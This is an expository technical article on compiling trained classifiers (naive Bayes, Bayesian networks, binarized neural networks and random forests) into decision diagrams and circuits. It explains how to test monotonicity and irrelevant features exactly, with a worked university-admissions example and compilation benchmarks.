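# Testing Monotonicity and Irrelevant Features Exactly on Compiled Classifiers

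## What is a compiled classifier, and what can be asked of it as a whole?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into "grant" and "deny". Most classifiers are trained on data and compute their outputs through arithmetic on probabilities or weights, which makes it hard to see how the output depends on the inputs. Compilation rewrites the classifier, without approximation, in a logical form such as a decision diagram, which lets us answer certain questions about all possible inputs quickly and exactly. Two of these questions are whether raising an input can ever turn a yes into a no, and whether an input ever affects the decision at all.

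### The decision function

The inputs of a classifier are its features. Unless stated otherwise, each feature here is binary, with value 0 or 1. An instance assigns a value to every feature, so a classifier with n features has 2ⁿ possible instances, and for each of them it outputs either 1 (a positive decision) or 0 (a negative one). However the classifier arrives at these outputs, it fixes a function f from instances to decisions. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call f the classifier's decision function. They work with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with a table of conditional probabilities at each node. Such a network computes the probability of the positive class c given an instance x and compares it with a threshold T:

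f(x) = 1 if Pr(c | x) ≥ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The idea does not depend on probabilities. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) applies the same symbolic treatment to decision trees, random forests and some types of neural network.

Since f is the complete input-output behaviour of the classifier, any exact statement about f is true of the classifier, including on instances that appear in no training or test set. But f records only which side of the threshold each probability falls on, so very different probabilities can give the same f. *Reasoning About Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003), which began this line of work by converting simple Bayesian classifiers into decision diagrams in order to reason about them, contains an example. Its network diagnoses pregnancy from three tests, with a threshold of 0.9 and a prior probability of pregnancy of 0.87. Chan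 and Darwiche calculated that changing the prior to any other value from 0.684 up to (but not including) 0.970 would leave every decision the same, although the reported probabilities would change.

### The admissions classifier

Shih and colleagues illustrate their method with a university admissions classifier small enough to write out in full. Its four features are whether the applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and has a grade point average that meets the university's expectation (G). The classifier is naive Bayes, so it treats the features as independent once the class is known. The prior probability of admission is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50.

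Each feature has a false positive rate, the probability that it is 1 for an applicant in the negative class, and a false negative rate, the probability that it is 0 for an applicant in the positive class. These rates determine two multipliers on the odds of admission, one for each value of the feature.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Multiplier if 1 | Multiplier if 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
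| W | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9.60 | 0.044 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.375 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
| G | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

Suppose an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time and passed the exam, but has a poor GPA. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 9.60, 3.50, 2.67 and 0.034 gives odds of about 1.29, which is a probability of 0.564. That exceeds 0.50, so the decision is positive. The same calculation for all 16 instances gives the whole decision function.

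| W | F | E | G | Probability of admission | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0426 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1438 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2933 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0060 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6105 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0354 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9057 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1218 | 0 |
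| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9732 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2552 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9890 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5642 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9971 | 1 |

Sorting the rows by W and G shows a pattern. When both are 1, all four decisions are positive. When neither is, the probability never rises above 0.0060 and all four are negative. When exactly one of them is 1, the decision is positive only if F and E are both 1 as well. The classifier therefore computes

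f = (W and G) or (F and E and (W or G)).

The formula contains no probabilities, and it agrees with the naive Bayes classifier on every applicant.

### The same function as a decision diagram

A table works for four features, but its length doubles with each additional one, and a formula can be awkward to reason about mechanically. Most of this work uses the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph of yes/no tests with a single root node and two sinks, marked 0 and 1. Every node except the sinks tests one feature and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. The tests on every path follow the same fixed order of features, although a path may skip some. An OBDD is reduced when it has no duplicate nodes and no node whose two edges lead to the same place.

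For the order W, G, F, E, the reduced OBDD of the admissions classifier has five test nodes.

| Node | Feature tested | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | W | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | G | sink 0 | node 4 |
| 3 | G | node 4 | sink 1 |
| 4 | F | sink 0 | node 5 |
| 5 | E | sink 0 | sink 1 |

The applicant with work experience and a poor GPA from the calculation above has W = 1, G = 0, F = 1 and E = 1. The path runs through nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5 to sink 1, which is a positive decision, as before. An applicant with W = 1 and G = 1 reaches sink 1 after two tests, because F and E can no longer change the decision.

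A full tree of tests on four features would have 15 nodes. Much of the saving comes from node 4, where two branches merge: one for applicants with a good GPA and no work experience (W = 0, G = 1), the other for applicants with work experience and a poor GPA (W = 1, G = 0). Before the naive Bayes classifier considers F and E, the odds of admission are 0.168 on the W = 0 branch and 0.139 on the W = 1 branch. F and E together multiply the odds by 9.33 if both are 1 and by at most 2.47 otherwise, and a positive decision needs odds of at least 1. On either branch, then, the applicant is admitted exactly when F and E are both 1. Because the remaining function is the same, one node can represent it for both branches. Any odds from 0.107 up to about 0.405 would have had the same effect, and the compiler of Chan and Darwiche uses intervals of this kind to find branches that it can merge.

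The amount of merging depends on the classifier and on the order of the features. Here, the order W, F, E, G would need six test nodes. Merging can save many nodes on larger classifiers. Shih and colleagues compiled a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. There are 65,536 possible instances, but the OBDD has only 630 nodes.

### Conditioning and entailment

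Most of what follows uses two operations on decision functions. The first, conditioning, fixes the value of one feature. For a feature X, f|x is the function f with X set to 1, and f|x̄ is f with X set to 0. To set X to 1 in an OBDD, we redirect every edge that enters a node testing X to where that node's 1-edge leads.

Consider the entrance exam, E. Setting E to 1 makes the 1-edge of node 4 run directly to sink 1, and the function becomes

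f|e = (W and G) or (F and (W or G)),

which is true exactly when at least two of W, F and G are 1. Setting E to 0 sends the same edge to sink 0. Both edges of node 4 then lead to sink 0, so the node is redundant and drops out. Node 2 loses its purpose for the same reason, and what remains is a test on W followed by a test on G:

f|ē = W and G.

So an applicant who passed the exam needs any two of the other three features, and one who failed it needs work experience and a good GPA.

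One function, g, entails another, h, when every positive instance of g is also a positive instance of h (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021, *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*). In the example, f|ē entails f|e. Of the eight combinations of W, F and G, f|ē is true only on the two with W = 1 and G = 1, and f|e is true on both of these and on two more. f|e does not entail f|ē, because an applicant with W = 1, F = 1 and G = 0 makes f|e true and f|ē false.

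### One decision, or all of them

Much of the literature on explaining classifiers deals with single decisions, and compiled classifiers can be used to explain these too. The main type of explanation is the PI-explanation (PI stands for prime implicant, a term from logic), which is a minimal set of an instance's feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed it a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, and both names are still used.

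The applicant with W = 1, F = 1, E = 0 and G = 0 is rejected, and Shih and colleagues list E = 0 and G = 0 as the only PI-explanation. A failed exam and a poor GPA are together enough for rejection, with or without work experience and whether or not this is a first application. Neither is enough alone. Work experience is irrelevant to this decision but can matter a great deal for other applicants. For an applicant with a good GPA and every other feature at 0, changing W from 0 to 1 raises the probability of admission from 0.0426 to 0.9057.

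A classifier-level explanation is a statement about the decision function over all instances. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) formally defines a feature as locally redundant for a decision when it appears in none of that decision's minimal sufficient reasons (PI-explanations), and as globally redundant when this holds for every instance. A globally redundant feature is one that never changes a decision. If flipping a feature changes the decision on even one instance, the other features' values cannot fix that decision, so the feature must appear in every PI-explanation for that instance.

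Explanations of single decisions can still reveal something about the whole classifier. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives a rule for protected features, such as gender, on which decisions should not depend. If some but not all of the sufficient reasons for a decision contain a protected feature, that decision is unbiased, but the classifier must make a biased decision on some other instance. The same reasoning applies to any feature. The applicant with all four features at 1 has three PI-explanations: W and G; W, F and E; and F, E and G. The exam appears in two of them, so this applicant would still be admitted after failing it, but an applicant with W = 1, F = 1 and G = 0 would not. Such an inference can prove only that a feature matters for some instance; proving that it matters for none, or that it never works in the wrong direction, requires covering every instance.

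Both checks concern pairs of instances that differ in a single feature x. The classifier is monotone in x if no pair goes from a positive decision to a negative one when x changes from 0 to 1. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who would be approved on a modest income and so should not be refused on a higher one if everything else is the same. In terms of conditioning, f|x̄ must entail f|x, as it does for the exam. The feature is irrelevant if the decision is the same within every pair, which makes f|x̄ and f|x the same function. In the exam, x is relevant because two of the eight pairs go from negative to positive.

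*Explaining Classifiers*, a master's thesis by Shih (2019), groups monotonicity and irrelevant variables as classifier-based techniques, in contrast to instance-based ones such as PI-explanations. Audemard and colleagues classify both checks as verification, because the user has an expectation and wants to know whether the classifier meets it. Each check must hold for every pair of inputs that differ only in the feature being tested. The admissions classifier has eight such pairs per feature, which a person can check by hand, while the congressional classifier has 32,768.

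## How is a trained classifier compiled, and at what cost?

We could compile any classifier with n features by running it on all 2ⁿ instances, but this is only practical for small n. Practical compilers instead set the features one at a time and look for partial instances (assignments to some of the features) that leave the same function of the remaining features. These can share a node, as two of them do at node 4 of the admissions diagram. The compiler has to recognise them without checking every assignment to the remaining features, and the method depends on the type of classifier.

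### Naive Bayes classifiers

Chan and Darwiche start by writing the threshold test in terms of odds. With c̄ for the negative class, an instance x gets a positive decision exactly when

Pr(c) / Pr(c̄) × Pr(x | c) / Pr(x | c̄) ≥ T / (1 − T).

Suppose the compiler has set some of the features to u, and let v stand for any assignment to the rest. Because naive Bayes assumes independence given the class, the likelihood ratio is a product s(u) × s(v), where s(u) = Pr(u | c) / Pr(u | c̄) and s(v) has the same form. The test becomes

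s(v) ≥ θ(u), where θ(u) = [T / (1 − T)] × [Pr(c̄) / Pr(c)] / s(u).

The features already set affect the classification only through one number, the threshold θ(u). Two partial instances leave the same function of the remaining features if no possible value of s(v) separates their thresholds.

Two of the four assignments to W and G merge at node 4 of the admissions diagram because no combination of F and E gives a value between their thresholds, 5.95 and 7.21. The other two assignments have thresholds of 0.03 and about 1,560. Every applicant reaches 0.03, and none reaches 1,560, so either of these assignments settles the decision by itself.

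The same reasoning limits the size of the diagram. After k features there are at most 2ᵏ partial instances. The remaining n − k features have 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ assignments, so s(v) takes at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different values, with at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 gaps between them. A threshold outside these gaps makes the decision constant and needs no further test. The number of nodes that test the next feature is therefore at most

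min(2ᵏ, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1).

This limit peaks at about 2ⁿᐟ² when half the features are set and falls geometrically on either side, so the whole diagram has O(2ⁿᐟ²) nodes. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm builds it in O(n2ⁿᐟ²) time. For the congressional classifier, with n = 16, the limits add up to 757 test nodes, not far above the 630 nodes in its actual diagram. Without the single threshold, the bound would be far weaker, because after k features are set, the remaining n − k binary features have 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different functions.

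The worst case still grows exponentially, with 2ⁿᐟ² reaching about a million for 40 features and about 10¹⁵ for 100. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. They also extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which are tree-shaped Bayesian networks with the class at the root and the features at the leaves. For binary features, their general size bound is O(2³ⁿᐟ⁴).

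Much of the difficulty comes from the precision of the classifier's numbers. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum, which makes naive Bayes a linear classifier, like logistic regression or a single neuron with a yes/no output. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compile a linear classifier with integer weights and an integer threshold into an OBDD. Setting a feature only shifts the threshold by an integer, so few different thresholds can occur at each level. The OBDD has O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

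To use this construction with real-valued weights, we multiply them by a power of ten and drop the remaining decimals. Shi and colleagues tried this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell images of the digit 0 from those of the digit 1. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. At five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory, which fits the bound, since each extra digit multiplies W by about ten. The diagram is exact for the neuron with truncated weights, but the original neuron may classify some instances differently, so a property verified on the diagram may not hold for the original.

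### The order of the features

The bound for naive Bayes holds for any feature order, but the diagram's actual size depends on the order. In the admissions classifier, W and G carry the most weight, and testing them first decides half of all instances after two tests. If F and E come between them, the diagram needs separate F and E tests for W = 0 and W = 1, so it has six test nodes instead of five.

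For other functions, the order can determine whether compilation is feasible. Suppose a classifier has 20 features in ten pairs and gives a positive decision when both features of at least one pair are 1. If the two members of each pair are adjacent in the order, the reduced OBDD needs one test node per feature, or 20 in total. If the first members of all ten pairs come before any of the second members, it needs 2,046. After the first ten tests, it must distinguish all 1,024 assignments, because each leaves a different set of second members that could still produce a positive decision. With 30 pairs, the first order needs 60 nodes and the second about two billion.

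### Bayesian networks of any structure

In a general Bayesian network, features can depend on each other even given the class, so we can no longer choose freely where to split the likelihood ratio into s(u) and s(v). The compiler that Shih describes looks for places where a split is still possible. It needs a binary non-feature variable H in the network such that, given H, the remaining features are independent of both the class and the features already set.

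For each assignment u, the compiler builds a smaller classifier for the remaining features, with H as the only link between them and the class. It obtains the new probabilities of the class and of H by inference on the original network. The smaller classifier makes a positive decision when

a₁ × Pr(v | H = 1) + a₀ × Pr(v | H = 0) ≥ 0,

where a₁ = Pr(c, H = 1 | u) − T × Pr(H = 1 | u), and a₀ is the same expression for H = 0. If a₁ and a₀ are both positive or both negative, the decision is the same for every v. If a₁ is positive and a₀ negative, the decision is positive exactly when

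Pr(v | H = 0) / Pr(v | H = 1) ≤ −a₁ / a₀.

The ratio on the left does not depend on u, so, as with naive Bayes, u matters only through one number, here −a₁/a₀. Let α be the largest ratio among the positive assignments v and β the smallest among the negative ones. Any other assignment to the same earlier features leaves the same function if its number falls in [α, β), which Shih calls the equivalence interval. The compiler stores an interval with each diagram it has built, and before it compiles a new smaller classifier, it searches for a stored interval that contains the new classifier's number. When a₁ is negative and a₀ positive, the same argument applies with H = 0 and H = 1 swapped.

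Most networks do not have a suitable H between every two features. The compiler therefore uses a block ordering, which arranges the features in a sequence of groups with a splitting variable between each group and the next. It can merge partial instances at the boundaries between blocks, but within a block it must enumerate every combination of values. If every block contains one feature, the size bound is O(2ⁿᐟ²), as for naive Bayes. A large block raises both the bound and the number of inference calls. It also restricts the feature order, since features in the same block must stay together.

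Shih compiled classifiers from several published networks. The table shows results from Andes, which models how well students solve physics problems, and from two other networks, tcc4e and emdec6g. In Andes, the class variable TryKinematics represents whether a student has learned to solve kinematics problems.

| Network | Features | Largest block | OBDD nodes | Compile time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
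| Andes, TryKinematics | 24 | 18 | 47 | 11,708 |
| tcc4e | 30 | 20 | 3,057 | 1,873 |
| tcc4e | 37 | 25 | 10,442 | 39,705 |
| tcc4e | 38 | 26 | 22,508 | 91,332 |
| emdec6g | 27 | 10 | 122 | 11 |
| emdec6g | 30 | 21 | 4,154 | 2,487 |
| emdec6g | 33 | 22 | 3,855 | 5,308 |

Most of the jumps in time come from growth in the largest block. Going from 27 to 30 features in emdec6g raised the time from 11 seconds to 41 minutes because the largest block grew from 10 features to 21, which increased its number of combinations from 1,024 to about 2.1 million. Going to 33 features added one more feature to the largest block and roughly doubled the time. In tcc4e, adding one feature to the largest block increased the time by a factor of 2.3.

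Compilation time also depends on how long each inference call takes. That time grows exponentially with the network's treewidth, which measures how far the network's structure is from a tree. Shih estimates a treewidth of 18 for Andes, compared with 10 for tcc4e and 7 for emdec6g. This helps explain why TryKinematics took more than three hours, although its largest block has only 18 features.

The TryKinematics diagram has just 47 nodes, so a slow compilation need not produce a large diagram. The compiler must work through the largest block before it can determine how simple the function is. According to Shih, a threshold that strongly favours one class can make both the diagram and the compile time small, while a balanced threshold generally gives larger diagrams.

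### Feature trees and early decisions

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, replace the block ordering with a tree. They start from a jointree, a standard structure for inference that groups the variables of a Bayesian network into overlapping clusters. The variables shared by two neighbouring clusters form a separator. Given their values, the variables found only on one side are independent of those found only on the other. A feature tree is a connected part of the jointree that contains the class and all the features.

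Any edge of the feature tree can split the features, provided that its separator contains neither the class nor a feature. The separator may hold several variables with any number of values, where the 2019 compiler needs a single binary H. Let u be an assignment to the features on the same side as the class, and let v be an assignment to the features on the other side. For two classes yᵢ and yⱼ,

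Pr(yᵢ, u, v) − Pr(yⱼ, u, v) = Σₛ Δ(s) × Pr(v | s), where Δ(s) = Pr(yᵢ, u, s) − Pr(yⱼ, u, s),

and the sum runs over all values s of the separator. The factors Pr(v | s) are never negative. If Δ(s) is zero or less for every s, then yᵢ cannot beat yⱼ whatever the remaining features are, so the compiler can rule out yᵢ straight away. If Δ(s) is positive for every s and against every other class, the decision must be yᵢ. In both cases, the compiler stops without looking at the remaining features. If the signs are mixed, it continues, even though the decision may in fact already be settled.

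The method works for any number of classes and produces one circuit per class. For class yᵢ, it builds a circuit that is true on exactly the instances that do not belong to yᵢ, then negates it. A two-class classifier can also use a threshold, as before.

Zhang and Darwiche ran their new compiler and the 2019 compiler on 554 problems from five networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The new compiler finished 492 and the old one 166. The programming language is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the new compiler was written in Python, which is usually slower than the Java used for the old one. Zhang and Darwiche also report times for four Andes classifiers.

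| Andes class | 2019 time (s) | 2026 time (s) | Speed-up | 2019 nodes | 2026 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TryKinematics | 11,708 | 12 | 976× | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 | 30 | 812× | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 | 1,936 | 14× | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| ValueKnownEq | 27,495 | 262 | 105× | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The speed-ups range from 14 to nearly 1,000, presumably because early decisions are possible much more often in some classifiers than in others. These figures are less certain than the results on the benchmark of 554 problems. The 2019 times match those in Shih's thesis to the second, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. Shih also counts 24 features in Andes, while Zhang and Darwiche count 22. The node counts are only roughly comparable because the 2019 compiler produces OBDDs and the new one produces a more general kind of circuit.

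These circuits consist of and-gates and or-gates, with negation only at the inputs. Zhang and Darwiche prove that the circuit for the instances outside a class is decomposable (the inputs of an and-gate never share a feature). Their pseudocode suggests that it is also deterministic (at most one input of an or-gate can be true at a time) and structured (all and-gates divide the features according to one fixed tree), though they claim neither property. Each or-gate combines terms that begin with different complete assignments to the same features, so no two terms can be true together. Each and-gate combines an assignment to the features of a left branch with a circuit over the features of the right branch, so the divisions all follow the feature tree.

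This argument applies to the circuit before the final negation. The released program could also simplify circuits in ways that destroy either property, so anyone who needs these properties would need to check the actual output. The properties matter here because entailment can be hard to test on a circuit that is only decomposable.

### Learning a diagram from counterexamples

There is no obvious way to split a neural network's features. Shih's compiler for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, treats compilation as a learning problem. It uses a method that Dana Angluin developed for learning automata from queries and Atsuyoshi Nakamura later adapted to OBDDs.

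The compiler first translates the network into a logical formula. This is possible because a binarized neuron only counts. Multiplying an input of −1 or 1 by a weight of −1 or 1 gives 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the neuron's output depends on whether the number of agreements reaches some limit. The compiler then starts with a very small hypothesis OBDD and repeats three steps:

1. Translate the hypothesis into a formula too, with five clauses per node.
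2. Ask a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment satisfying a formula or proves that none exists, for an input on which the network and the hypothesis disagree.
3. If there is such an input, use it to find a node that wrongly treats two different cases as one, and split that node.

When the solver proves that no disagreement exists, the hypothesis is correct and the loop ends. Building a final diagram of N nodes takes about N calls to the solver. The method also runs the network on individual inputs to decide how to split nodes, which can take more than 6N² runs.

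Learning the function over all inputs would take too long for most networks, so the compiler can restrict the search for disagreements to a region, such as all images within a given Hamming distance of a chosen image. For black-and-white images, this distance is the number of pixels that differ. The diagram for a small radius can serve as the starting hypothesis for a larger one.

Shih tested this on two networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from eights. One is a fully connected binarized network with 64 inputs (8 × 8 pixels), five hidden neurons and an accuracy of 94%. The other is a convolutional network with 256 inputs (16 × 16 pixels), neurons that output 0 or 1, and an accuracy of 97%. Shih compiled regions around an image of each digit and around a drawing of a smile, with a time limit of one hour. The table shows the largest radius reported for each image.

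| Inputs | Centre image | Radius | Images in region | OBDD nodes | Compile time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Digit 0 | 7 | 704,494,193 | 2,202 | 2,166 |
| 64 | Digit 8 | 7 | 704,494,193 | 2,431 | 3,168 |
| 64 | Smile | 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 3,336 |
| 256 | Digit 0 | 6 | 377,519,940,289 | 1,469 | 450 |
| 256 | Digit 8 | 6 | 377,519,940,289 | 3,345 | 3,486 |
| 256 | Smile | 5 | 8,987,138,113 | 3,269 | 1,661 |

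The convolutional network was easier to compile despite being larger, because each neuron in its first layer takes only nine pixels as input, while each hidden neuron of the fully connected network takes all 64. Shih found that an 8 × 8 version of the convolutional network could be compiled over all images. The smile was harder than either digit, possibly because the training data contained nothing like it and the networks behave less regularly around it. The solver calls were the main bottleneck, and running the network became a second one as the diagrams grew.

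A diagram compiled for a neighbourhood is valid only inside it. A region of 704 million images is large in absolute terms, but it contains only about one in 26 billion of the possible 64-pixel images. Around the digit 0, the 256-input network gives the same decision on every image within a radius of 3, so the compiled diagram is the constant 0 and all 256 pixels are irrelevant within that radius. At a radius of 4, the diagram has 12 nodes, so some pixels matter.

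When we test a single feature on such a diagram, changing one pixel of an image at the edge of the region can produce an image outside it, where the diagram's output is only a by-product of the learning process. If we condition the diagram on that pixel in the usual way, some of the pairs we compare will include these meaningless outputs. A valid test must be limited to pairs in which both images lie inside the region, and even then it supports conclusions only about that region.

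### Compiling a network neuron by neuron

Shi and colleagues compile networks over all possible inputs. They require binary inputs and step activations, which make every neuron output 0 or 1. The weights can be any real numbers. Each neuron is then a linear classifier with binary features, and the compiler of Chan and Darwiche can turn it into an OBDD. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

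1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold, but if C is 1, both are necessary. The neuron therefore computes (C̄ and (A or B)) or (C and A and B), where C̄ means that C is 0.

Connecting the neurons' diagrams in the same way as the neurons gives a logical circuit for the whole network, but this circuit does not yet allow fast checks. Shi and colleagues convert it into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a generalisation of the OBDD that branches on formulas over sets of features and can be exponentially smaller. Working from the inputs to the output, they combine the SDDs of each gate's inputs into a new SDD. Combining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, but a long series of these steps can produce an exponentially large diagram, so a network may still fail to compile.

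With this method, Shi and colleagues compiled convolutional networks with 256 inputs over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. A network that distinguishes zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy became an SDD with 5,900 nodes. They also trained two networks to distinguish ones from twos, using the same architecture but different random seeds. The network with 98.18% accuracy became an SDD with 1,298 nodes, and the one with 96.93% accuracy became an SDD with 203 nodes. The size of the SDD therefore depends on the function the network learns as well as on its architecture.

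All three networks used the small convolutional design of Shih's 256-input network, with two convolution layers and a single output neuron. Each neuron takes far fewer than 256 inputs, which keeps the individual diagrams small. The exact neuron compiler converted the networks to SDDs without shortening their weights. But the networks were trained with sigmoid activations, which Shi and colleagues then replaced with steps, so the diagrams describe the networks with step activations.

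### Random forests

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree converts easily into a formula that is true when the tree votes for a given class. Counting the votes is more difficult. Encodings for SAT solvers usually use auxiliary variables to do this, so the resulting formula is not a function of the features alone.

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) avoid auxiliary variables by using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two values in order. When the values are 0 or 1, the larger is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so a comparator can also take two formulas and return two new ones. If we feed in one formula per tree, the k-th output is true exactly when at least k trees vote for the class. With two classes and n trees, the output at position n/2, rounded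 up, is the forest's decision function, except that a tie counts for both classes.

More than two classes require a comparison between each pair. Class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when

(trees that vote for i) + (trees that do not vote for j) ≥ n.

Ji and Darwiche sort all 2n of these formulas and take the n-th output. The formula for class i is the conjunction of its comparisons with every other class.

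This encoding is fast. On 19 datasets with up to 100 trees per forest, it took at most 7.11 seconds for all classes together. Ji and Darwiche also tried 1,000 trees on each dataset, and the slowest case took 323.9 seconds and produced circuits totaling 3.8 million nodes. All the trees were shallow, with a maximum depth of four.

The result is a plain circuit, however, and even finding out whether any input makes such a circuit true can be hard. To get a more useful form, Ji and Darwiche replace each "and" and "or" in the sorting network with an operation that merges two decision graphs into one. These merges use most of the computing resources, as the following averages per class show.

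| Dataset | Features | Trees | Plain circuit nodes | Time (s) | Decision graph nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,355 | 0.1 | 39 | 1.1 |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 3,080 | 0.1 | 1,783 | 14.4 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 0.7 | 293,176 | 2,227.6 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 | 2,560,011 | 3,154.9 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 0.1 | 581,795 | 454.7 |
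| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 0.1 | 341,053 | 156.1 |

The number of trees alone is a poor predictor of compiled size. A hundred trees for threeOf9 reduce to 39 nodes because they jointly compute a simple function of nine binary features, while nine trees for waveform-21 need more than 300,000 nodes. Classifiers for 12 of the 19 datasets compiled with 50 trees or more.

Ji and Darwiche also compare their plain circuits with the decision diagrams of an earlier compiler. For a forest of 100 trees on the ecoli dataset, the earlier compiler took 3,297 seconds and theirs took 7.11, though the earlier times come from another paper. The gap overstates the progress on any task that needs a tractable form, because a decision diagram is more tractable than a plain circuit. Their decision graphs are the fairer comparison, but these are not OBDDs either, because they have no fixed feature order and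 a path can test the same feature more than once. Many features are also not binary, because continuous measurements become a series of intervals. Ji and Darwiche designed these graphs for explaining single decisions, and the tests of monotonicity and irrelevance for OBDDs do not automatically apply to them.

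## How is monotonicity tested on a decision diagram?

Monotonicity in one feature means that raising it alone never turns a positive decision negative. A decision function is monotone as a whole if this also holds when several features rise at once. To state this precisely, write x ≤ x′ when every feature with value 1 in x also has value 1 in x′. Then f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

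Checking this definition directly on the congressional classifier, whose features are 16 votes, would mean comparing about 43 million pairs of different instances with x ≤ x′. It is enough to check the 524,288 pairs that differ in a single vote, because a function is monotone exactly when it is monotone in every feature.

If f is monotone, it is monotone in each feature, because raising one feature is a special case of raising several. For the converse, suppose that f is monotone in each feature, x ≤ x′, and f(x) = 1. We can turn x into x′ by raising the features in which they differ one at a time, in any order. No step can turn the positive decision into a negative one, so f(x′) = 1. Any violation involving several features therefore contains a violation involving just one.

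### Conditioning twice

To test one feature X, we condition f on X = 0 and on X = 1 and check that f|x̄ entails f|x. For work experience in the admissions classifier, the two functions are

f|w̄ = G and F and E,

f|w = G or (F and E).

Any applicant who satisfies f|w̄ has a good GPA, which is enough to satisfy f|w, so the classifier is monotone in W. The reverse entailment fails because a good GPA alone satisfies f|w but not f|w̄.

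We can check entailment between two OBDDs with the same feature order by following both diagrams at once, giving each feature the same value in both. The first function fails to entail the second exactly when some assignment leads to sink 1 in the first diagram and sink 0 in the second. In the admissions diagram, W is at the root, so f|w̄ starts at node 2 and f|w at node 3. Both nodes test G. If G is 0, node 2 leads to sink 0 and node 3 leads to node 4. Sink 0 entails every function because it has no positive instances. If G is 1, node 2 leads to node 4 and node 3 leads to sink 1, which every function entails. These two comparisons cover all eight pairs of applicants who differ only in work experience.

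Different assignments often lead to the same pair of nodes, and we need to examine each pair only once. Checking entailment between diagrams with s and t nodes therefore takes O(st) time. Conditioning never makes an OBDD larger, so testing all n features of a diagram with N nodes takes O(nN²) time, as Horiyama and Ibaraki show in *Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Knowledge-Bases* (1999). The result holds for any OBDD, although they were studying how to store knowledge bases.

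### Testing each node once

Horiyama and Ibaraki also give a faster test that removes the factor n. Let f₀ and f₁ be the functions at the ends of the root's 0-edge and 1-edge. Then f is monotone exactly when f₀ and f₁ are both monotone and f₀ entails f₁, because raising the root's feature switches the function from f₀ to f₁, while raising any other feature changes the input within one of them. Applying the same rule to f₀ and f₁, and so on down the diagram, shows that f is monotone exactly when the 0-branch entails the 1-branch at every node.

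The admissions diagram passes at all five nodes.

| Node | Feature | 0-branch | 1-branch | Why the 0-branch entails the 1-branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | E | sink 0 | sink 1 | sink 0 entails everything |
| 4 | F | sink 0 | node 5 | sink 0 entails everything |
| 3 | G | node 4 | sink 1 | everything entails sink 1 |
| 2 | G | sink 0 | node 4 | sink 0 entails everything |
| 1 | W | node 2 | node 3 | sink 0 entails node 4, and node 4 entails sink 1 |

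The two entailments needed at the root were already established at nodes 2 and 3. The algorithm therefore works upwards from the sinks and stores, for every pair of nodes u and v, whether u entails v. For a new pair, let X be whichever of their features comes first in the order. Then u entails v exactly when u's 0-branch entails v's 0-branch and u's 1-branch entails v's 1-branch. If one of the nodes does not test X, its function is the same for both values of X, so the node itself is used in place of both branches.

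The table already contains all the answers needed for a new pair, so each pair takes constant time. There are at most N² ordered pairs, and the final check at each node is a single lookup, so the whole test takes O(N²) time. It may compute entries it never uses.

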